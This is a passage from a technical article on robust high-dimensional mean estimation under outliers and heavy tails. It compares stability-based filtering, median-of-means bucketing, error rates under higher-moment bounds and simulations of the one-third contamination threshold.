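For each A, the weights can drop the 1% of averages that exceed the threshold, and the remaining terms can't average more than σ²δ². The same weights also control the mean, because the average deviation in any direction is at most the square root of the average squared deviation, so it is at most σδ. The rounding step from the first result then turns the weights into a stable subset.

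This short argument would fail on the raw sample. In the running example, the threshold Q² was about 400, but condition (ii) allowed second moments of only about δ²/ε′, or 5. For that sample, Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore had to show that the capped values were on average much smaller than their maximum. With buckets, the contamination fraction in the stability condition is 0.1, so condition (ii) allows 10σ²δ², and it is enough to bound the largest remaining term.

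However, the constant c is tiny. Depersin gives a failure probability of e^(−k/180,000), plus a term for the algorithm's own randomness, without trying to optimise the constants. Under this bound, a guarantee with τ = 0.001 requires more than 1.2 million buckets. The example with 500 buckets shows how the method works, but this theorem gives no useful guarantee for it.

### Why the buckets must be random

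The counting argument assumes that each bucket contains independent draws. An adversary who controls the order of the data could break this assumption without changing any values. Suppose the data come from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and arrive sorted. If the statistician cut them into consecutive blocks of 20, the block averages would run from nearly 0 to about 7, and their median would be about 0.69, which is the distribution's median rather than its mean.

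Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore shuffle the points after the adversary has finished. In the proof, they apply the same shuffle to the original, clean sample. Because the shuffle is independent of the data, the shuffled clean points are still independent draws, and the counting lemma holds for their bucket averages. The averages the algorithm receives differ from these in at most εn buckets. The adversary can inspect the whole sample before choosing which points to replace, but can't influence which points share a bucket.

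### The same link, from the algorithm's side

Hopkins and colleagues found the connection through a computational problem they call spectral sample reweighing. The input is any set of n points, which need not be drawn from a distribution. Suppose that for some centre ν and some weights, each at most 1/((1 − ε)n), the weighted second moment around ν is at most λ in every direction. The task is to find a centre and weights that keep this moment within a constant multiple of λ, with each weight now allowed to be as large as 1/((1 − 3ε)n).

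They prove that a version of the filter solves this problem with a factor of 60. In each round, a point's loss is its squared distance from the current weighted mean along the direction of largest variance, so the filter's average loss is close to that variance. A standard regret bound from online learning limits how far the filter's total loss can exceed that of any fixed weights, including the good weights assumed to exist. The regret is small because both the good weights and the filter's starting weights are nearly uniform. The loss of the good weights is also small, apart from a term for the error in the current weighted mean, which the variance certificate controls. Over O(d) rounds, the largest variance averages at most 60λ, so it is at most 60λ in at least one round. Earlier analyses needed a specially constructed measure of progress instead of a standard regret bound.

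Hopkins and colleagues call a centre ν of this kind a spectral centre. Lugosi and Mendelson's estimator looks for a combinatorial centre, a point from which at most an ε share of the data lies farther than √λ in any direction. The two notions are equivalent up to constants. To see why a spectral centre is also a combinatorial centre, suppose 40% of the points lie more than 10√λ from ν in some direction. Weights that can drop only 30% of the points must keep distant points making up at least 10% of the data, and each contributes at least 100λ before weighting. The second moment therefore exceeds λ, and ν is not a spectral centre. The proof of the converse uses duality and the random Gaussian vector.

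Because of this equivalence, an algorithm designed for outliers also solves the heavy-tailed problem. The true mean μ is a combinatorial centre of the bucket averages, so it is also a spectral centre, and the assumption behind the reweighing problem holds. The filter finds a spectral centre, which is also a combinatorial centre, so by the overlap argument it lies within O(r) of μ.

Hopkins and colleagues prove separate guarantees for the two problems. Their guarantee for corrupted data holds with constant probability and needs n to be at least of order d·log d/ε, while their subgaussian guarantee assumes no outliers. Diakonikolas and colleagues handle both problems at once and also treat the raw sample. For bucketed data the difference is small, since an extra 1% of corrupted buckets would only change the constants in the definition of a combinatorial centre.

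Hopkins and colleagues are more specific about running time. The table compares the running times of the median-of-means algorithms for n = 10,000, d = 100 and k = 500, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the third row, the algorithm's own randomness makes it fail with probability 10^(−u), and the table takes u = 3.

| Algorithm | Order of running time | Operations in the example |
|---|---|---|
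| Samuel Hopkins, sum of squares | n²⁴ + nd | 10⁹⁶ |
| Cherapanamjeri, Flammarion and Bartlett, descent | n⁴ + n²d | 10¹⁶ |
| Depersin and Lecué, semidefinite descent | nd + ukd | 1.2 million |
| Hopkins and colleagues, filter on bucket averages | k²d² + nd | 2.5 billion |
| Hopkins and colleagues, matrix multiplicative weights | k²d + nd | 26 million |

The last method scores points in many directions at once instead of one at a time, so it needs far fewer rounds than the filter. Depersin and Lecué's algorithm has the smallest count, but Hopkins and colleagues consider it relatively impractical because it uses semidefinite programming.

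### Which efficient estimator came first

Diakonikolas and colleagues describe their algorithm as the first efficient one with a subgaussian rate under strong contamination. They write that the results of Depersin and Lecué and of Lei and colleagues had covered only additive contamination. A NeurIPS reviewer asked them why those results were limited to the additive case. Hopkins and colleagues, writing at the same time, credited Depersin and Lecué with solving the robust and heavy-tailed problems simultaneously.

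The claim is accurate for the 2019 text of *Robust subgaussian estimation of a mean vector in nearly linear time*, which assumes independent inliers. An adversary who removes points after seeing the sample can violate that assumption. For example, if the adversary removes the ten largest values, the remaining points are no longer independent draws.

Depersin and Lecué later adopted the stronger model. In the 2021 thesis, Depersin lets the adversary see all the data before modifying any of it, notes that the inliers may then be correlated, and states the error bound for this setting. *Polynomial-Time Near-Optimal Estimation over Certain Type-2 Convex Bodies* (2025) restates the published theorem with an adversary who replaces observations arbitrarily. The journal received Depersin and Lecué's manuscript in April 2020 and a revision in November. Diakonikolas and colleagues posted their paper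 that July, so these dates alone don't show who first had a theorem for the stronger model.

The 2019 result is easy to extend to strong contamination, because the counting lemma holds for the clean bucket averages before the adversary acts, and replacing m points can spoil at most m buckets. Depersin and Lecué's algorithm could therefore already withstand such contamination, as long as the adversary didn't control the buckets. The more important advance in 2020 was proving that no specialised algorithm is needed, because bucketing followed by any stability-based method is enough.

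### Sparse means

The combination has since proved useful when the mean is sparse, with at most s of its d coordinates different from zero. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Sparse Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, use buckets to reduce the problem to one with 1% contamination, and then run a stability-based filter that looks only for excess variance in (nearly) sparse directions. With a sample of order

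(s²·log d + log(1/τ))/ε,

their error is O(√ε). The dimension enters only through its logarithm, and the confidence term is again added and not multiplied. No earlier efficient estimator for heavy-tailed sparse means had achieved the additive form, even without outliers.

Bucketing alone is not enough in this setting. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that when the draws are √d times random coordinate vectors, as in the earlier example, a sample much smaller than d has no large stable subset. They therefore compute a rough initial estimate and clip every coordinate to within order √s of that estimate. Clipping can change a point's direction from the mean, which can increase the variance in some sparse directions. To limit this increase, they assume that each coordinate has a bounded fourth moment.

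The slow step is the search for a sparse direction with too much variance, which takes time of order at least d⁴ with existing solvers. Iakovidis and Pensia (2026), in *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation*, reduce the dependence on d to d² when s is small. For d = 10,000, this factor drops from 10¹⁶ to 10⁸, before other factors. However, their heavy-tailed estimator needs a sample size that grows as s⁴ instead of s², and they state its guarantee for a success probability of 0.99, not for arbitrarily small τ.

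## The third result: smaller error when the covariance is known and higher moments are bounded

The √ε term in the first two results is unavoidable when only the covariance is bounded, because a share ε of the distribution can then lie at distance 1/√ε from the rest. A bound on higher moments rules this out. Suppose the covariance is the identity and, for some p of at least 4, every unit vector v satisfies

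(E|⟨v, X − μ⟩|^p)^(1/p) ≤ σ_p.

If a fraction ε of the mass lies at distance D from the mean, it contributes εD^p to the p-th moment, so D is at most σ_p·ε^(−1/p). An adversary who deletes that mass moves the mean by about εD, which is at most σ_p·ε^(1−1/p).

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that stability-based algorithms attain this smaller contamination error. With ε′ of order ε + log(1/τ)/n as before, and below a small constant, a sample of n draws contains, with probability at least 1 − τ, a subset of at least (1 − ε′)n points that is (2ε′, δ)-stable with respect to μ and 1, where

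δ = O(√(d·log d/n) + σ_p·ε^(1−1/p) + σ_4·√(log(1/τ)/n)).

If the covariance is σ²I, any stability-based algorithm that receives the corrupted sample and ε′ returns an estimate with error O(σδ), even if σ is unknown. A linear change of coordinates turns any other known, invertible covariance into the identity.

For ε = 0.01, with constants ignored, the contamination term is 0.1 for a bounded covariance and 0.032 for p = 4. For Gaussian data it is of order ε√log(1/ε), or 0.021. The improvement is large relative to the total error only when there is plenty of data. In the running example, with d = 100 and n = 10,000, the dimension term is 0.21, so assuming p = 4 lowers the total error only from 0.34 to 0.27. With a million points, the total falls from 0.12 to 0.06.

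### A lower bound on the variance of every large subset

In the first result, condition (ii) of stability only capped the variance. Here, for p = 4 and a large sample, the deviation it allows, δ²/ε, is of order √ε, which is 0.1 at 1% contamination. Ignoring constants, every subset that keeps 99% of the points must therefore also have a variance of at least 0.9 in every direction.

The certificate for the mean depends on this lower bound. Suppose the inliers had variance 0.5 in some direction, but the filter accepted any variance up to 1. Outliers could then add 0.5 to the variance undetected. Shifting the mean by s adds s²/ε to the variance, so with ε = 0.01 they could move the mean by √(0.5 × 0.01), or about 0.07. If the statistician knew that the true variance was 0.5, the excess would be obvious.

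The smaller error requires the moment bound as well as the known covariance. A distribution with 1% of its mass at distance 10 from the mean can have variance 1, and deleting that 1% removes nearly all of the variance. Under the fourth-moment bound, that 1% can lie at most 3.2σ_4 from the mean and contribute at most 0.1σ_4² to the variance.

The proof uses duality, truncation and Talagrand's inequality, as in the bounded-covariance case, but the truncation must be more precise. The threshold Q is now of order

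σ_p·ε^(−1/p) + (1/ε)·√(d/n).

The earlier proof only needed the capped values min(xᵀAx, Q²) to have expectation at most 1. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that this expectation differs from 1 by at most 2σ_p²·ε^(1−2/p), which is within the allowed δ²/ε.

For the lower bound in a given direction, the large subset with the least variance leaves out the εn largest projections. Since at most εn projections exceed Q, the remaining sum of squares is at least the sum of the capped squares minus εnQ². Talagrand's inequality shows that the capped sum is close to its expectation in all directions at once. This part needs no minimax theorem, because finding the worst subset and the worst direction are both minimisations and can be done in either order. The bound holds for every large subset, so it still holds after the proof removes a few more points to correct the mean.

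### Why bucketing loses the improvement

Bucketing removes the logarithm in the second result, but it also keeps the error at order √ε, even for Gaussian data. This is because the number of buckets is proportional to εn when contamination dominates, so each bucket holds on the order of 1/ε points. Outliers can then corrupt a constant fraction of the buckets, and each bucket average has a standard deviation of order √ε.

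Smaller buckets do better. With m points in each bucket, outliers affect up to a share εm of the averages, whose standard deviation is 1/√m. Treating σ_p as a constant, the contamination term for the averages is

(εm)^(1−1/p)/√m.

For p = 2 this is √ε for every m. For larger p it grows with m, from ε^(1−1/p) for single points to √ε when m = 1/ε.

In *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, de Juan and Mazuelas (2025) determined the contamination error of median-of-means in one dimension when the bucket size suits the distribution. If the variance is finite, the error is of order √ε, which is the best possible. For subgaussian distributions, whose tails are about as light as a Gaussian's, it is of order ε^(2/3). They prove a matching lower bound, so median-of-means can't reach the optimal ε√log(1/ε) for this class. At 1% contamination, ε^(2/3) is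 0.046 and ε√log(1/ε) is 0.021. For Gaussian data, and for a class of symmetric distributions that includes the heavy-tailed Student's t, the error is of order ε.

A rough calculation explains the exponent 2/3. Outliers move the median of the averages by about εm/√m, or ε√m. If the distribution is skewed, that median also differs from the mean by an amount of order 1/m. The two errors balance at about ε^(2/3) when m is about ε^(−2/3), which is 22 points per bucket at 1% contamination. A symmetric distribution has no skew to average away, so buckets of one point are best. The √ε error for Gaussian data therefore comes from the large buckets in the 2020 theorem, and smaller buckets avoid it.

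Symmetry also lowers the best possible error in higher dimensions. Peng, Prasadan and Neykov (2026), in *Robust mean estimation under star-shaped constraints with heavy-tailed noise*, prove that the smallest possible error due to contamination is √ε when only the variance is bounded, but ε when the noise distribution is known or symmetric. They use a tournament among candidate means arranged in a tree to show that these rates are statistically achievable.

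### Why efficient algorithms need to know the covariance

Only the third result requires a known covariance, although Peng and colleagues describe the 2020 algorithms as requiring one. The obstacle is computational, since Lugosi and Mendelson's trimmed mean attains the smaller error without knowing the covariance but takes exponential time. When the covariance is unknown, filtering and reweighting methods have an additional error of order √(‖Σ‖ε), because outliers can go undetected in directions where the inliers vary little.

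Samuel Hopkins and Jerry Li gave evidence in 2019 that this loss may be unavoidable for efficient algorithms. They showed that several natural ways of improving on √ε would also solve the small-set expansion problem, which asks whether a graph contains a small group of vertices with relatively few edges leaving it. Their evidence assumes that this problem is hard in the worst case. They also reduced a variant of the problem directly to robust mean estimation, but assuming that the variant is hard is less standard.

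Other evidence comes from lower bounds for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages of chosen functions. These bounds don't rely on an unproved hardness assumption, but they apply only to such algorithms. According to Oliveira and colleagues' summary, they suggest that no efficient statistical query algorithm can achieve an error below √ε with a sample that grows more slowly than d², even if higher moments are bounded. Neither these bounds nor Hopkins and Li's results prove that every efficient algorithm must fail.

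Sum-of-squares methods achieve the smaller error for an unknown covariance, but they require more than bounded moments. The bound must also have an algebraic proof of a restricted form that the algorithm can use, a property called certifiable hypercontractivity. The required sample size grows as d^O(p). For d = 100, even d⁴ is 100 million points.

### One rate for every moment order

The 2020 theorem left three gaps in the error bound. The dimension term has an extra factor of √log d, the confidence term is multiplied by σ_4, and the theorem does not cover p between 2 and 4. At p = 3, the contamination term should be ε^(2/3), or 0.046 at 1% contamination.

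Oliveira and colleagues close these gaps. Let ν_p be the largest value of (E|⟨v, X − μ⟩|^p)^(1/p) over all unit vectors v, so that ν_2 = √‖Σ‖. They prove stability with a radius r of order

√(tr(Σ)/n) + ν_2·√(log(3/τ)/n) + inf ν_p·ε^(1−1/p),

where the infimum is over all p ≥ 2. The last term therefore uses whichever moment gives the smallest error. For a standard Gaussian and ε = 0.01, it would be 0.10 with p = 2 and 0.042 with p = 4. The minimum is 0.031, near p = 10, because for larger p the growth of ν_p outweighs the gain in the exponent.

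The argument already given for the bounded-covariance case also removes the logarithm here. To remove σ_4, Oliveira and colleagues cap the squared projections at B² and bound the variance of a capped square by B²ν_2², so only the second moment enters the confidence term. They choose B to be at most of order r/ε, which keeps a random deviation of Bν_2·√(log(1/τ)/n) within the r²/ε that stability allows. Capping lowers the expected squares by at most ν_p^p/B^(p−2) for every p ≥ 2, so p = 3 needs no separate treatment.

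Their algorithms attain this rate without taking p or ν_p as inputs when the covariance is known or is an unknown multiple of the identity. Oliveira and colleagues write that earlier stability-based methods typically need both inputs. This is true of a filter that stops at a variance threshold calculated from δ, but the filter in the 2020 appendix stops once it has removed 2ε of the weight, so it doesn't need them either.

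The new algorithms work much like the filter, but in each round they subtract a guess Σ̂ of the true covariance Σ from the weighted covariance before looking for the top direction, and they never remove more than a fraction α of the weight. A wrong guess adds an error of order √(αγ), where γ is the difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Σ̂ − Σ. If the covariance is known, the guess can be exact and γ is zero. It is also zero if Σ = σ²I and the guess is zero, so σ can remain unknown in that case.

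When the covariance is unknown, guessing zero adds a term of order √(α‖Σ‖), so the error is again of order √ε. Partial knowledge of the covariance still helps. If the variances in all directions lie between 0.9 and 1, then γ is at most 0.1, and the extra term at α = 0.01 is 0.03, about the same as the contamination term for p = 4.

Subtracting the covariance can also give a better guarantee than changing coordinates to make it the identity. In the earlier example, one coordinate has variance 1 and ninety-nine have variance 0.01, so with n = 10,000 the dimension term √(tr(Σ)/n) is 0.014. Changing coordinates makes all one hundred directions count equally, and converting the error back gives a bound of 0.1, even without the logarithm.

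### The one-third threshold

The stability theorem allows α up to 1/2, but the algorithms' guarantee requires α below 1/3. Ideally, the algorithms would minimise the largest eigenvalue of M_w − Σ, which is a convex function of the weights w. But they can't compute M_w because it is centred at the unknown mean μ, so they centre it at the weighted mean instead.

Suppose the weighted mean is a distance D from that of the best weights, with D much larger than the radius r. The ideal objective is then at least about

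((1 − α)/α)·D²

above its minimum, while using the wrong centre introduces an error of up to about 2D². The algorithm is sure to make progress only if (1 − α)/α is greater than 2, which means α < 1/3. The ratio is 99 at α = 1%, but only 2.3 at 30%. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt had previously found the same threshold for ε. Above it, a descent method can get stuck at weights arbitrarily far from optimal.

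Oliveira and colleagues ran simulations with 500 points from a standard Gaussian in 5 or 10 dimensions. They replaced between 10% and 49.5% of the points, chosen at random, with copies of the point (3, 0, …, 0). They ran each of four algorithms for 1,000 rounds and averaged the errors over ten repetitions.

With the step sizes from the theory, three of the algorithms were still far from converged after 1,000 rounds. This is consistent with their bounds, in which the error from stopping early shrinks as the inverse fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The fourth algorithm, mean-induced mirror descent, limits each step according to how far it moves the weighted mean. It converged much faster, but every step requires solving a quadratic program, and choosing its main tuning parameter optimally requires knowing ν_2.

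The other three did much better with a step-size schedule that the theory doesn't cover. In five dimensions, mean-induced mirror descent and the projected subgradient method reduced the error to between 0.17 and 0.25 within ten rounds. The two methods that multiply the weights by a factor in each round still had errors of 0.24 to 0.84 at that point, and needed about 100 rounds to reach a similar error.

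With up to 30% contamination, all four algorithms came close to the mean of the surviving clean points, but they all broke down between 30% and 40%. At 40%, where the outliers shift the sample mean by about 1.2, only mean-induced mirror descent still had a smaller average error than the sample mean. At 45% and above, the algorithms found weights with a smaller top variance than the clean data, but their estimates were far from the true mean. Because the outliers are all at one point, weights that keep them and the nearest clean points have very little variance.

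The simulations support the one-third threshold but don't test the new rates for different p. The clean data are always Gaussian, the adversary ignores the sample when choosing which points to replace, and at least 10% of the data are outliers.
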